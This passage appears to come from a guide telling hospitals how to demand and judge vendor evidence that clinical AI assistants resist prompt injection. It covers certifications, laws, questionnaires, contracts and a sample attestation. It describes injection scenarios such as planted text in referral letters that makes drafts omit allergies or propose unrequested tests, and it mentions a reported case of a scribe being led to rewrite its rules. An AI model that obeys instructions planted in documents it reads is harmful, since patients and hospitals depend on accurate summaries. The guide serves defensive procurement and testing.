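The current criteria date from 2017. Each comes with "points of focus", hints for the auditor about what to look at. The AICPA last revised these in October 2022, a month after Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", and none of them mentions it.

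A vendor can still choose to include a control against injection, since each company designs its own controls and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria. If the vendor lists "security staff review the injection detector's alerts every week", the auditor might pick eight weeks from the period and check that someone signed off each review. That would be good evidence that the reviews took place, but the detector could have missed every attack. The full report lists each control with the auditor's test and its result, which a badge on the vendor's website does not, so the hospital should ask for the report and search it for such controls.

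The report also describes the system's boundaries, and it may carve out (exclude) other companies that the vendor relies on. If the assistant sends every letter to an outside model provider and the report carves that provider out, the auditor did not examine the provider's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors of AI applications to check whether a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report had AI-specific risks in its scope, and to look separately for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. A hospital can make both checks itself.

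In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria that do mention prompt injection. According to Fitzgerald, the draft cuts the criteria from 61 to 50 and adds points of focus on AI, including one on prompt injection under the access control criterion CC5.6. But points of focus are not individually required, and guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being prepared. A vendor could therefore pass under the new criteria without an injection test, though its auditor would be more likely to ask about one. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the rules for describing the system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

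Comments on the new criteria close on 15 January 2027, and the draft would apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027. Vendors may adopt the final version early, but Fitzgerald expects most Type 2 periods starting in 2027 to still use the current criteria. A hospital buying in the next year should assume that any SOC 2 report it receives is based on criteria that do not mention injection.

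*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). A certified vendor should be able to supply any attack tests behind its certification. "Business risk" is a broad term, so a hospital can't assume it covers prompt injection through a referral letter.

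### ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation assesses its risks, selects controls, checks them against a reference list of 93, and records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. An outside certification body audits this system and issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between.

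None of the 93 controls in ISO 27001 mentions prompt injection. One calls for security testing during development, and a vendor could include injection tests there, but the certification body would check only that the vendor has a testing process and follows it. It would not test the assistant itself. The certificate's scope line may also cover only one office or hosting service and leave out the product on offer. The hospital should read the scope line first and then request the Statement of Applicability.

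ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. This is closer to what the hospital wants to know, because a vendor that sells a language model product should find injection among its risks. The standard's guidance gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as examples of security threats specific to AI, but not prompt injection. (Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, and inversion recovers private training data from the finished model.)

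A vendor can list prompt injection in its risk register, judge the risk acceptable, record that decision and keep its certificate. The certificate therefore doesn't show what the vendor did about injection. The register entry is more useful, because it shows how likely the vendor thinks an injection is and who accepted the residual risk.

### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST is an American organisation whose security certifications are common in healthcare. Its AI security certification comes closer to covering prompt injection than any other certificate a vendor is likely to present. An outside assessor carries out the assessment, and HITRUST reviews a sample of it before issuing the certificate. The ai1 version is added to one of HITRUST's two lighter general assessments, e1 or i1, and the ai2 version is added to the most demanding one, r2.

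The certification has up to 44 requirements specific to AI security, which HITRUST selected with 13 threats in mind. One of these threats is prompt injection, which HITRUST lists among the attacks that arrive through a model's input.

HITRUST's closest requirement to a product test is that the vendor assess the security of its AI system, for example by red teaming or penetration testing. The vendor must do this at least once a year and before deploying a new model or new or significantly changed infrastructure. It must then take whatever measures it deems necessary. HITRUST's published wording gives poisoning and model inversion as example threats. It doesn't name injection, although it cites OWASP's advice on prompt injection as a source.

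The assessor might check this requirement by sampling the vendor's security reports and confirming that the tests took place on time and led to action. The assessor does not have to attack the product, and the requirement sets no maximum attack success rate. A vendor could meet the requirement by testing only for poisoning once a year. Changing the system prompt or loosening a filter would not clearly trigger a new assessment, because the requirement refers only to new models and infrastructure.

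HITRUST bases certification on an average score, which must be at least 83 for ai1 or 62 for ai2. An ai1 assessment has 44 requirements, so a vendor could in principle score zero on seven and 100 on the other 37, and still average 84. That is an extreme case, and HITRUST has separate rules for gaps and corrective action, but the hospital should still ask for the full report because the scores for individual requirements matter more here than the certification letter.

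The hospital should also check whose system the certificate covers. Only the organisation that provides the working AI product or platform can hold one, so a hospital can't obtain it for a vendor's service. A certificate held by the vendor's cloud platform does not cover the assistant either. An ai1 assessment can exclude outside providers, but an ai2 assessment cannot. The certificate lasts as long as the general certification it accompanies, and ai2 holders have an interim assessment after a year that includes a sample of the AI requirements. A vendor that fails the AI part receives a "validated only" report, which is easy to mistake for a certificate.

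### Penetration test letters

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system. The vendor usually shows customers a short letter instead of the full report, because the report would help attackers. A typical letter gives the test dates, the systems tested and the number of weaknesses at each severity level, and often adds that the vendor has fixed the serious ones.

In a conventional test of the referral assistant, testers would try to bypass the login, reach another hospital's data, or alter the database behind the chart lookup. These are real dangers, but the testers might spend the whole week on them without giving the model a document to read.

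The phrase "the OWASP Top 10, including injection" is especially misleading in these letters, because it can be true even if the testers never attempted a prompt injection. OWASP publishes several top-ten lists. The oldest and best known covers web applications, and its "injection" category means SQL injection and similar attacks. The hospital should ask which list the testers used, and whether they sent attack documents through the fax, email and upload routes.

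If they did, the letter is a summary of an attack test, and the hospital should ask for the full results.

### What Heidi's list of certificates answers

On its Heidi compliance page (2026), dated 26 June, the scribe company Heidi cites certifications and privacy rules to reassure prospective customers. In response to "You say you're compliant but prove it," it lists ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 and says it meets HIPAA, the GDPR and the APP, which are privacy rules in the United States, Europe and Australia. It advises customers to check other vendors for the same kind of third-party certification, look at their trust centres and request detailed documents.

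This is reasonable advice about privacy and security management, but the page does not mention prompt injection, even though Mindgard had got the scribe to rewrite its own rules less than five months earlier. A company could hold both certificates, follow all three sets of privacy rules and still fail such a test. For example, an audit that confirms engineers review access rights every quarter does not check how the model responds to a typed request.

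Heidi may have better evidence than this page, which is a list of short answers for clinicians. The company had told Mindgard that new safeguards blocked the attack. A buyer should ask for the test results behind that statement, which would be more direct evidence than anything on the page.

The list also mixes certificates with laws. HIPAA is a US law, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces it, does not issue or endorse HIPAA certificates. "HIPAA compliant" is therefore the vendor's own claim, even when a consultant has supplied a seal.

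### Standards an examiner could test against

Several technical documents cover prompt injection, and a hospital can name one in a request. They differ in how much an examiner can check against them.

OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, updated in August 2026, explains the risks and suggests defences. It has no pass mark, so "compliant with the OWASP LLM Top 10" has no fixed meaning. A vendor that uses the phrase should explain what it did about each risk.

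OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is better suited to an examination. It lists statements to verify at three levels of strictness, including a group of requirements on defending against prompt injection. An examiner can confirm, for instance, that the software treats outside documents as untrusted and screens them before the model reads them. The vendor's statement should give the AISVS release number and the level, since the project revises its text. Even a full pass would show mainly that the defences are present, and attack tests are still needed to measure how often they fail.

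The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025, March 2025 edition). It distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection and describes what an attacker needs for each. A tester can use its categories to state which attacks a test included and left out, but the taxonomy contains no requirements to pass or fail.

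NIST is also writing a cybersecurity profile for AI (IR 8596). It released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with an initial public draft to follow, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. The profile sorts advice on AI under the headings of NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) notes that the profile offers recommended considerations rather than specific requirements and is voluntary for most organisations. No certification to the profile exists, so a vendor's claim to be "certified to the NIST AI profile" is false.

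EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI from the European standards body ETSI, grew out of a UK government code of practice. It lists indirect prompt injection as one way AI security differs from ordinary software security. It requires developers to test a system's security before release and recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. This is probably the easiest standard for a European hospital to cite in a contract, because it uses "shall" for duties and "should" for recommendations. Like the others, it doesn't set an attack success rate.

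These documents leave the choice of examiner to the buyer. California's AB 1405, from September 2026, provides for a state register of AI auditors. The register may help a hospital find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about them. A listing would not show that the auditor knows how to attack a language model, or did so during the audit in question.

### US law on medical devices and patient data

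US law has no general requirement to test clinical software for prompt injection. Two sets of rules come close to such a requirement, but one may not cover the referral assistant.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", meaning medical devices that include software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise one must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, and a list of the software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The section does not mention prompt injection, but the FDA asks for threat modelling and security testing in its guidance, and a company whose device relies on a language model would struggle to justify leaving injection out. A hospital can ask for the relevant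 parts of the company's threat model.

Section 524B doesn't cover many hospital products because they are not legally medical devices. Software for administrative work generally isn't one, and an AI scribe that only drafts a note for the doctor to check may not be either. Congress also excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition, provided that it doesn't analyse images and that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Among medical devices, the section doesn't cover those that need no FDA submission. It covers devices that the FDA authorised before it took effect in March 2023 only if the company changes them enough to need a new submission.

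The referral assistant's vendor might argue that the product is not a medical device because the nurse and the clinician can both read the letter. That argument would be weaker if the nurse had no time to open the letter. Being exempt affects the product's legal status but does not make it less likely to omit an allergy.

HIPAA's Security Rule applies whether or not the product is a device. It requires the hospital, and any vendor that handles PHI on its behalf, to make an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI. Data theft through an outbound link is plainly a confidentiality risk, and a false statement that injected text adds to a chart is arguably an integrity risk. A thorough analysis of the referral assistant should therefore include prompt injection, although the rule does not name it.

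A vendor that handles PHI for a hospital is a "business associate", and the hospital must obtain satisfactory assurances that the vendor will protect the information. The vendor usually gives these by signing a contract called a business associate agreement. The agreement gives the hospital legal rights and obliges the vendor to report breaches, but it covers only the vendor's future conduct. It includes no test results, and a vendor can sign it without ever having tested its product against attacks.

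In January 2025 the US health department proposed requiring business associates to verify in writing, at least once every 12 months, that they have the HIPAA Security Rule's technical safeguards in place. A person with suitable expertise would write the analysis supporting the verification, and someone with authority at the company would certify it. The draft would also require a penetration test at least once a year.

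The January 2025 text is a proposal and creates no duty by itself. If a vendor refers to "the new HIPAA verification requirement", the hospital should ask for the citation of a final rule and read what it requires. A hospital can also ask for yearly verification by contract without waiting for the law. The contract would have to name prompt injection, because the proposed safeguards are mostly conventional ones, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, and a vendor could truthfully verify all of them without testing the model.

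### The European Union and England

The EU's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Planted text in a referral letter fits that description well. The article also lists threats such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection can reasonably count as such an input, but the Act does not use the term or set a test for it.

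These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including systems that triage patients in emergency care. The later date is for AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. A tool that sorts routine referrals might fall into either group or neither, depending on what the vendor says it is for. Until those dates, a vendor's claim that it "meets Article 15" is voluntary, and the hospital should ask which tests support it.

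In England, the NHS assesses digital tools with the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a questionnaire on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. The vendor submits answers and evidence, and the NHS organisation buying the tool reviews them. DTAC is therefore not a certificate, and a pass at one hospital does not bind another. Its security section has asked for an external penetration test covering the OWASP Top 10, which again can be confused with OWASP's other lists.

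In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log and write a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys the product. Both standards predate prompt injection, but it fits well within them. "Text in a referral letter causes the draft to omit an allergy" is a hazard with a cause, an effect on the patient and a set of controls, and the clinical safety officer who signs the log would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital can ask the vendor to show the log entry for this hazard, and the safety case is incomplete without one.

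NHS England's April 2025 guidance applies these requirements to ambient scribes. It also treats a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as likely to be a medical device, which its manufacturer must register with the UK regulator. Manufacturers of the lowest class of device declare their own compliance with the rules. NHS England's later register of scribe suppliers also relies on self-certification. A scribe could therefore appear on both registers without any outside examiner having tested how it responds to a spoken prompt injection.

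### The Veterans Affairs scribe contract

A large buyer can require more than the law does. In March 2026 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) invited bids to supply its hospitals with ambient scribes for five years (solicitation 36C10B26R0006). A summary of the solicitation, *VA Solicitation for Enterprise Ambient Scribe AI SaaS Solutions* (2026), gives a ceiling of $775,720,000 and up to 4.7 million user-months of licences.

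In *Clinical AI Can Be Jailbroken in Three Prompts*, a newsletter on federal health technology, Womack (2026) writes that bidders must sign a Statement of Attestation certifying that they comply with the VA's Trustworthy AI Framework. Womack says the framework covers bias, transparency, explainability and accountability, and that the contract requires no prompt injection testing or red teaming.

In its *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* notice (2026), the VA asks for compliance with federal security standards and privacy laws. The summary adds FedRAMP Moderate (a federal cloud security authorisation), the VA's own authority to operate, and principles of trustworthy and unbiased AI. It also lists monitoring, corrective action plans and disclosure of changes. Neither document mentions a Statement of Attestation or prompt injection, but the exact terms are in the solicitation's attachments.

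Womack's account warrants some caution because its headline says the VA had "just contracted" for the tools when bids were not due until 6 April. The claim about testing may still be right. FedRAMP covers the general security of a cloud service, and a vendor could sincerely promise to follow trustworthy AI principles without anyone having tested the product by attacking it. But a hospital that wants to copy the VA's attestation, or a vendor that cites it as proof of safety, should produce the signed form and the framework it refers to. Individual orders under the contract may also add tests that the main solicitation lacks.

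The duty to disclose changes is worth copying into any attestation, because every document in the table below describes a product or company as it was when someone examined it.

| Document | Who stands behind it | What they examined, and when | Was prompt injection tested? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Independent accounting firm | Design and implementation of controls at one point in time | Not required | The listed controls existed then |
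| SOC 2 Type 2 | Independent accounting firm | The same controls over a stated period | Not required; read the list of tests | The listed controls operated during that period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Certification body | Management of information security, usually over a three-year cycle | Not required | The company manages security within the stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | Management of AI risks, usually over a three-year cycle | Not required; read the risk register | The company has a process for assessing AI risks |
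| HITRUST ai1 or ai2 | HITRUST, using an outside assessor's work | AI security controls on a working system | On the threat list, but no set attack test or pass rate | The system's average score met the threshold |
| Penetration test letter | Security testing firm | The systems in scope during the test dates | Only if the scope includes it | The testers found the stated weaknesses and no others |
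| FDA authorisation under section 524B | The FDA, reviewing the company's evidence | The device as submitted | Not named in the law; read the threat model | The submission met the FDA's requirements |
| Business associate agreement | The vendor and the hospital | Nothing; it is a contract | No | The vendor has accepted legal duties for PHI |
| Statement that a product meets Article 15 | The vendor, until the duties apply | Whatever the vendor chose | Only if the vendor shows tests | The vendor has made the claim |
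| DTAC answers and DCB0129 safety case | The vendor, with review by the NHS buyer | The product's safety, security and data protection | Not named in DCB0129; read the hazard log | The vendor has answered the questions and recorded the hazards it identified |
| VA scribe attestation, as Womack describes it | The vendor | Compliance with the VA's AI framework | Not according to Womack; check the signed form | The vendor has committed itself to the framework |

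## Writing the evidence request and judging the answer

A vendor can send a hospital every document in that table without showing how the referral assistant responds to planted text in a letter. The hospital has to ask for that evidence specifically, because a general question will usually get a vague answer.

### The questions in the HSCC guide

American hospitals can start from Appendix G of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, which lists 94 questions for vendors, 69 of them specific to AI. The council announced the guide on 15 April 2026 in *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026). It had formed an AI task group of 115 healthcare organisations in October 2024, according to *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025).

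Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health and Ed Gaudet, founder and chief executive of Censinet, led the writing. The sixteen other contributors came from organizations including hospitals, insurers, device makers and security companies. Censinet sells risk management software to hospitals, including a tool that automates vendor assessments (Censinet, 2026). A week after the guide came out, the company was promoting it as "quickly becoming the benchmark" in *The Health Industry Playbook for Securing AI Third Parties* (2026). A company that sells such software benefits when hospitals send long questionnaires. The questions may still be good, but asking all 94 isn't necessarily better than asking ten good ones.

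Two questions in the AI section directly concern injection. Question 9 covers the controls that prevent data poisoning or adversarial inputs, and question 21 covers how the vendor mitigates prompt injections and adversarial attacks. Under each, the vendor is to "describe", "explain" or "detail" its input validation, testing, monitoring and defences. A vendor could reply that it uses layered input validation, tests regularly against adversarial inputs and applies strict guardrails. That reply would cover most of the points and might be entirely true, but the hospital would still not know whether anyone had tested the assistant with a malicious letter.

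The same appendix is stricter on other subjects, telling vendors to provide their latest penetration test summary, bias assessment results and clinical study results. Censinet says on its website that the council treats transparency as "proof, not survey responses". This is true of parts of the guide, which lists test plans and results among its minimum evidence, but the two injection questions ask for survey responses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The HIPAA Security Rule Is About to Change* says more generally that annual questionnaires and signed business associate agreements are not evidence that a vendor's controls are operating.

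The wording also suggests text that a user types. Question 21 mentions filtering "for prompts", and the guide's threat modelling advice on injection refers to "user prompts". The referral assistant's vendor could answer truthfully about the box where the nurse types and leave out the fax line. A hospital should therefore name each input from its map and ask for a document or a record wherever a question asks for a description.

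| What the guide's question invites | What the hospital can request |
|---|---|
| A description of input validation | A list of every check, with its version, its threshold and the inputs it covers |
| An explanation of adversarial testing | The full report of the latest injection test, with designs, attempts and successes for each harm |
| Details of defences against manipulation | For each rule outside the model, a record of the system refusing a forbidden action |
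| Details of monitoring for unusual inputs | An alert raised by a test letter, with the sender, the time and the name of the person who reviewed it |
| An explanation of residual risks | The risk register entry for each untrusted input, and the name of the person who accepted the risk |
| A description of how the vendor validates outside models | The exact model version, and test results for the finished product that uses it |

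### Tests before go-live and the contract behind them

The guide lists six AI-specific security tests for the implementation phase. They are sensible, but the guide doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what counts as a failure. The hospital and the vendor can agree on both in advance. For the referral assistant, the tests might look like this.

| Test in the guide | A version that the product can fail |
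|---|---|
| Adversarial testing against the injection routes in the threat model | Testers send an agreed number of attack designs by fax, secure email and upload, with a limit on successes for each harm |
| Input validation and output filtering | The software must remove hidden text from a letter and reject a draft with an invalid order code |
| Least privilege for agents | The EHR must refuse when the assistant's account requests a second patient's chart |
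| Monitoring and alerting | A named person must respond within one working day to a letter that the detector is known to flag |
| Treating output as untrusted | The viewer must not fetch a test image whose address appears in a draft |
| Separating system instructions from user input | In the complete prompt, the letter must not appear under the developer's role or the nurse's |

These tests come after the hospital has signed the contract, when it has less power to insist on repairs. The contract should therefore make go-live, and preferably the first large payment, depend on passing them. The first clause of the sample contract language in Appendix E says that live use requires the vendor's written approval after a successful pilot. The hospital should also require its own approval.

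None of the 17 clauses in Appendix E mentions prompt injection. The last clause, on quality assurance, is the most useful. It requires the vendor to supply security testing results "including adversarial robustness" and to update them with each model version. The clause would be specific if it added "and, for prompt injection through each input listed in the exhibit, the number of attack designs, attempts and successes."

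### The evidence package

The hospital can send every bidder the same list of eight requests, which makes the replies much easier to compare.

1. The product map. The hospital sends the map it has drafted, and the vendor corrects it and adds one complete prompt for a test patient.
2. The deployed configuration. This lists the version of the model, system prompt, filters and tools, with every threshold, permission and data connection. A vendor that wants to keep its system prompt secret can supply a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits it. The hospital can then confirm that the tested prompt and the installed prompt are the same without reading either.
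3. The list of controls. For each control, the vendor states which harm it should prevent, whether it relies on a model's judgement, and who can switch it off.
4. An independent test report with raw counts. Percentages alone hide the number of attack designs behind them.
5. Known failures. These include attacks that still work, whoever found them, and attacks that the vendor has repaired, with the dates.
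6. Residual risk, in clinical terms. "Some adversarial inputs may affect output quality" is too vague. "A planted sentence may make the draft propose a blood test that nobody requested" tells a clinician what to look for.
7. The upstream model supplier. The vendor names the company, says which of its safeguards are switched on and whether it can change the model without notice, and confirms that a business associate agreement covers the letters.
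8. A named signatory, with the authority to speak for the vendor.

The known failures deserve particular attention because vendors have the most reason to leave them out. An empty list more often suggests that nobody has attacked the product seriously than that the product is very good, so the hospital can ask how many attacks the testers tried.

Some hospitals will use software to read the replies. Censinet's assessment tool, for example, summarises uploaded documents such as SOC 2 reports and penetration test results, and the company reports that it saves an average of 3.5 hours per assessment. But a vendor's documents are untrusted content too, and a summary can omit which version the testers attacked. Censinet says that a human analyst reviews and approves the tool's recommendations. That analyst should read the original report when judging the injection evidence.

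### How much to request at each impact level

The guide requires vendors at every level to identify their AI components and third parties, and it adds controls as the impact rises. A hospital can divide the evidence package the same way, because requesting all eight items for a tool that schedules staff meetings would waste time. Each level in the table includes everything above it.

| Impact level | Reasonable request |
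|---|---|
| Low | Product map, model supplier, and a named contact who confirms them in writing |
| Medium | Deployed configuration, list of controls, known failures, and the vendor's own injection test with raw counts |
| High | Independent test of the vendor's standard configuration, proof that each control works, residual risk in clinical terms, and a senior signatory |
| Critical | Independent test of the hospital's own installation, and the part of the clinical safety case that deals with injection |

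This is stricter than the guide, which suggests that hospitals consider independent validation, and only at the critical level. The extra step is justified for a product like the referral assistant, whose summaries affect how soon patients are seen. If no independent report exists, the hospital can run its own test instead.

A small hospital may have one person for all its vendor reviews. The guide advises small and rural organisations to use the essential baseline questions, but Appendix G doesn't mark which ones are essential. For a product that reads outside documents, a workable minimum is:

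- one complete prompt for a test patient, and a list of everything the product reads
- the product version, the model version and the model supplier's name
- a live demonstration in which the product's account fails to open a second chart and the viewer fails to load a test image
- the latest injection test with its raw counts, or a written statement that the vendor has never run one
- a named person's signature, an expiry date and a promise to report changes

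During the demonstration, the hospital can run its own test with a letter that includes a request to open the summary with the clinic's new telephone number. If the draft opens with the number, the product has followed an instruction in a letter, and the vendor has to explain why it wouldn't follow a harmful one. If it doesn't, the hospital has learned very little from a single attempt.

A small hospital can also contact existing customers, as the guide recommends for all buyers, and ask whether any have tested the product. The sample contract language treats security assessments as confidential, so a customer may need the vendor's permission to share its results, which the vendor has reason to give if the results are good.

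### Two attestations for the referral assistant

Suppose the vendor's first reply is a single signed sentence: "All inputs are validated, and the product is protected against prompt injection."

The first half would be true even if the software only checked that each upload was a PDF. The second half gives no test, version or date, so it would be hard to prove false. If a letter caused the software to leave out an allergy the next day, the vendor could reply that the product was protected and that no protection is perfect. A useful way to judge any attestation is to ask what finding would make it untrue.

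The vendor then repairs build 4.2 by removing allergies from the model's task, and pays for a new test. The second attestation covers the repaired build, 4.3, and each clause contains something the hospital can check. All the details are invented.

> This statement covers referral assistant build 4.3 in the configuration listed in Annex A, as installed at the hospital.

An engineer can compare Annex A with the installed system line by line. The words "as installed" prevent a dispute like the one between Mindgard and Doctronic over which system the testers had attacked. If the vendor tested its standard configuration instead, the clause should state this and list the differences.

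> The assistant's account can open only the matched patient's chart and cannot sign orders or send messages. The viewer loads no remote content. The model does not write the allergy section.

The vendor can make these promises unconditionally because they hold whatever the model does. The engineer can test the first three in a morning and confirm the fourth by following a letter through the software. One successful request for a second chart would prove the clause false.

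> The security company named in Annex B attacked this configuration from 14 to 25 September 2026. The vendor paid for the test but did not control the methods or the findings.

The vendor normally pays for the testing, but the hospital should ask the testers to send it the report directly, so that nobody can edit it on the way. The hospital should also check that the testers have tested language model products before and that a clinician worked on the attack letters.

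> The testers knew the defences, saw every draft and could revise their letters. They designed 90 attacks and sent each one 10 times, by fax, secure email and upload.

This clause gives the attack budget, meaning the time, information and attempts that the testers had. It shows how hard someone tried.

> None of 60 designs lowered the urgency (0 of 600 letters). Two of 30 designs made the draft propose a test that the letter did not request (6 of 300 letters). The detector flagged 11 of 1,000 clean letters.

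The hospital can use these counts to calculate its own upper bounds, such as about 5% of similar designs for urgency. It can use the clean-letter count to rule out a detector set too strictly for everyday use.

> Both successful designs still work. The vendor will explain them to the hospital's security staff in confidence.

Most vendors will dislike signing this clause, but it is probably the most useful one for clinicians, because it tells them to check that the letter really requests each proposed test. It also makes the hospital responsible for the risk, since the hospital can't claim to have been unaware of it if a patient is later harmed in this way. The hospital should therefore record what it did to address the risk.

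> The testers did not try handwritten letters, languages other than English, or attacks from inside the hospital's network. This statement does not cover false information in a letter or the review of drafts by hospital staff.

The hospital should compare the test's exclusions with its own referrals. If the test excluded handwritten letters and a fifth of the hospital's letters are handwritten, that exclusion may matter more than any of the results, and those letters should go straight to a nurse. Every test has exclusions and many vendors leave them unstated, so a long list is not a bad sign. The vendor cannot vouch for the hospital's nurses, so the hospital has to test their part of the process itself.

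> This statement expires on 31 March 2027, or as soon as any item in Annex A changes.

Without an expiry date, the vendor could still be showing customers the September results three years later. The six-month limit is a judgement, and a product that rarely changes might reasonably have a longer one.

> Signed by the vendor's chief information security officer, who has read the full test report.

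When a named officer signs, the hospital has someone to call and the vendor has a reason to check the facts first. The proposed HIPAA changes would also require a certified yearly verification, but Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) reports that the US health department has moved the proposal to its long-term agenda and estimates final action in July 2027. For now, a hospital that wants such a signature has to require it in the contract. The guide's sample language already requires the vendor's security chief to certify that systems are safe to reconnect after a serious incident, and a hospital can reasonably ask for the same certification before first connecting them.

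### Secrecy and the model supplier

Vendors often object that disclosure would help attackers. This justifies restricting the text of attacks that still work, and perhaps a detector's exact threshold, but not withholding the number of attempts or the list of permissions. For example, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the assistant can't send email.

The vendor can protect the sensitive parts of the report by giving the hospital a summary with all the counts and exclusions, and letting one or two of the hospital's security staff read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor doesn't want to send the report, it can show it on a shared screen. The testers should write the summary, because a vendor that writes its own may leave out the worst result.

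Confidentiality should have limits too. The guide's sample language protects each party's obligation to report safety events to regulators. But it doesn't clearly permit a hospital to warn another hospital about a dangerous weakness when no law requires a report. The contract can allow such a warning after the vendor has had a set time to fix the weakness, or immediately if patients are in danger.

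A second objection is that the model supplier won't share its details. The supplier may withhold the training data and the model's internal workings, but the hospital doesn't need either to judge the referral assistant. It needs the supplier's name, the model version and the safeguards in use, all of which the vendor must know to run its own product. Testers can then attack the finished assistant without the supplier's help.

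Sometimes the vendor doesn't know which model version it is running because it has asked the supplier for the newest one. It then cannot freeze the configuration, and a test from September may have been run on a model that the hospital never uses. The usual remedy is to request a fixed version. If the supplier doesn't offer one, the vendor has to disclose this in the attestation, which should expire much sooner.

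### The cost of testing

Good testing takes a lot of work, and a small vendor may have many customers asking for it at once. If a clinician spends two minutes scoring each of the 900 attacked drafts for the second attestation, the scoring takes 30 hours. Writing the attacks and checking the clean letters take additional time.

A shared report spreads this cost. The vendor pays for one independent test of its standard configuration and gives the results to every customer under the same confidentiality terms. Each hospital then tests only what differs in its own installation, such as the account's permissions, the fax route and the detector's threshold. If a hospital has changed the system prompt or given the assistant another tool, the shared results may no longer apply, and the attacks on the draft need repeating. Several hospitals can also pay for a test together, which gives them more influence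 over what the testers try.

A hospital with capable security staff can run the test itself, using a test copy and synthetic patients supplied by the vendor. This may be cheaper than hiring a security company, although the guide notes that a duplicate system always costs money and takes staff time. The contract has to permit the attack. The sample language forbids customers from reverse engineering the product or trying to extract the model, and a tester who got the assistant to reveal its system prompt might be accused of breaking that rule. The audit clause lets the hospital inspect the vendor's systems and security controls, but it doesn't mention attacking them.

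The vendor can remove the doubt by stating that "the customer and its contractors may attack the test copy, including by prompt injection, and may keep the results." It should also confirm that its agreement with the model supplier allows this.

If a vendor says that testing costs too much but also refuses to let the hospital test, cost does not explain the refusal. The hospital may decide not to pursue testing for a low-impact product, but someone has to test a high-impact product before patients depend on it.

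### Warranties and liability

A vendor that says nobody can promise zero successful attacks is right, and the hospital should trust it more for saying so. The vendor can still give a warranty, a contractual promise that a stated fact is true, about facts under its control. It can warrant that the listed controls are present and switched on, that the test took place as described, and that it has disclosed every failure it knows about. It shouldn't warrant that no letter will ever mislead the model, because it would be making a promise it can't keep or relying on fine print to escape it.

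A warranty needs a remedy. The guide's sample language gives the hospital a discount when the system is unavailable for too long. The same method would work for controls. Fees for a feature would stop while a warranted control is missing, and the hospital could switch the feature off without breaking the contract. If the vendor didn't restore the control within a fixed number of days, the hospital could end the contract.

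The sample liability language caps the total the vendor can owe, except for data security breaches, privacy violations, gross negligence and a few other cases. The cap would probably not apply if an injection sent patient records to a stranger, but it probably would if the injection harmed a patient by removing an allergy from a summary, unless the vendor had been grossly negligent. The guide's commentary warns against inappropriately capping damages for patient harm from AI, but the sample wording doesn't include an exception for it. A hospital buying a clinical product should ask for one, or at least for a separate and higher cap.

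Another clause makes the vendor cover claims arising from the AI's output, "subject to Customer's proper use". Suppose the vendor's manual tells staff to verify every summary against the original letter, but the hospital never had enough staff to do that. After an injury, the vendor could argue that the nurse hadn't checked the summary and that the hospital must pay. The contract should define proper use as the review that the hospital plans to do, and the vendor should agree to that plan before go-live.

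The vendor also needs enough money to pay. One of the guide's questions is about insurance for AI-related liability. The hospital should request the policy or a certificate and check whether it excludes AI errors or harm from a deliberate attack. A lawyer who knows the local law should review all of these terms, as the guide advises.

### Accepting, restricting or refusing

A hospital cannot make the decision from a score alone. The *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, the finance industry's security group, likewise does not turn questionnaire answers into a risk rating, and requires each institution to apply its own judgement. A hospital can apply the five decisions in the healthcare guide's template to the injection evidence as follows.

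| Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence matches the installed configuration, every severe harm is within its agreed limit, and the hospital can carry out the review that the remaining risk requires |
| Approve with conditions | The evidence is good for some uses, and the hospital can switch off or avoid the others |
| Pilot only | The injection evidence is already adequate, but the hospital still needs to learn how staff use the product |
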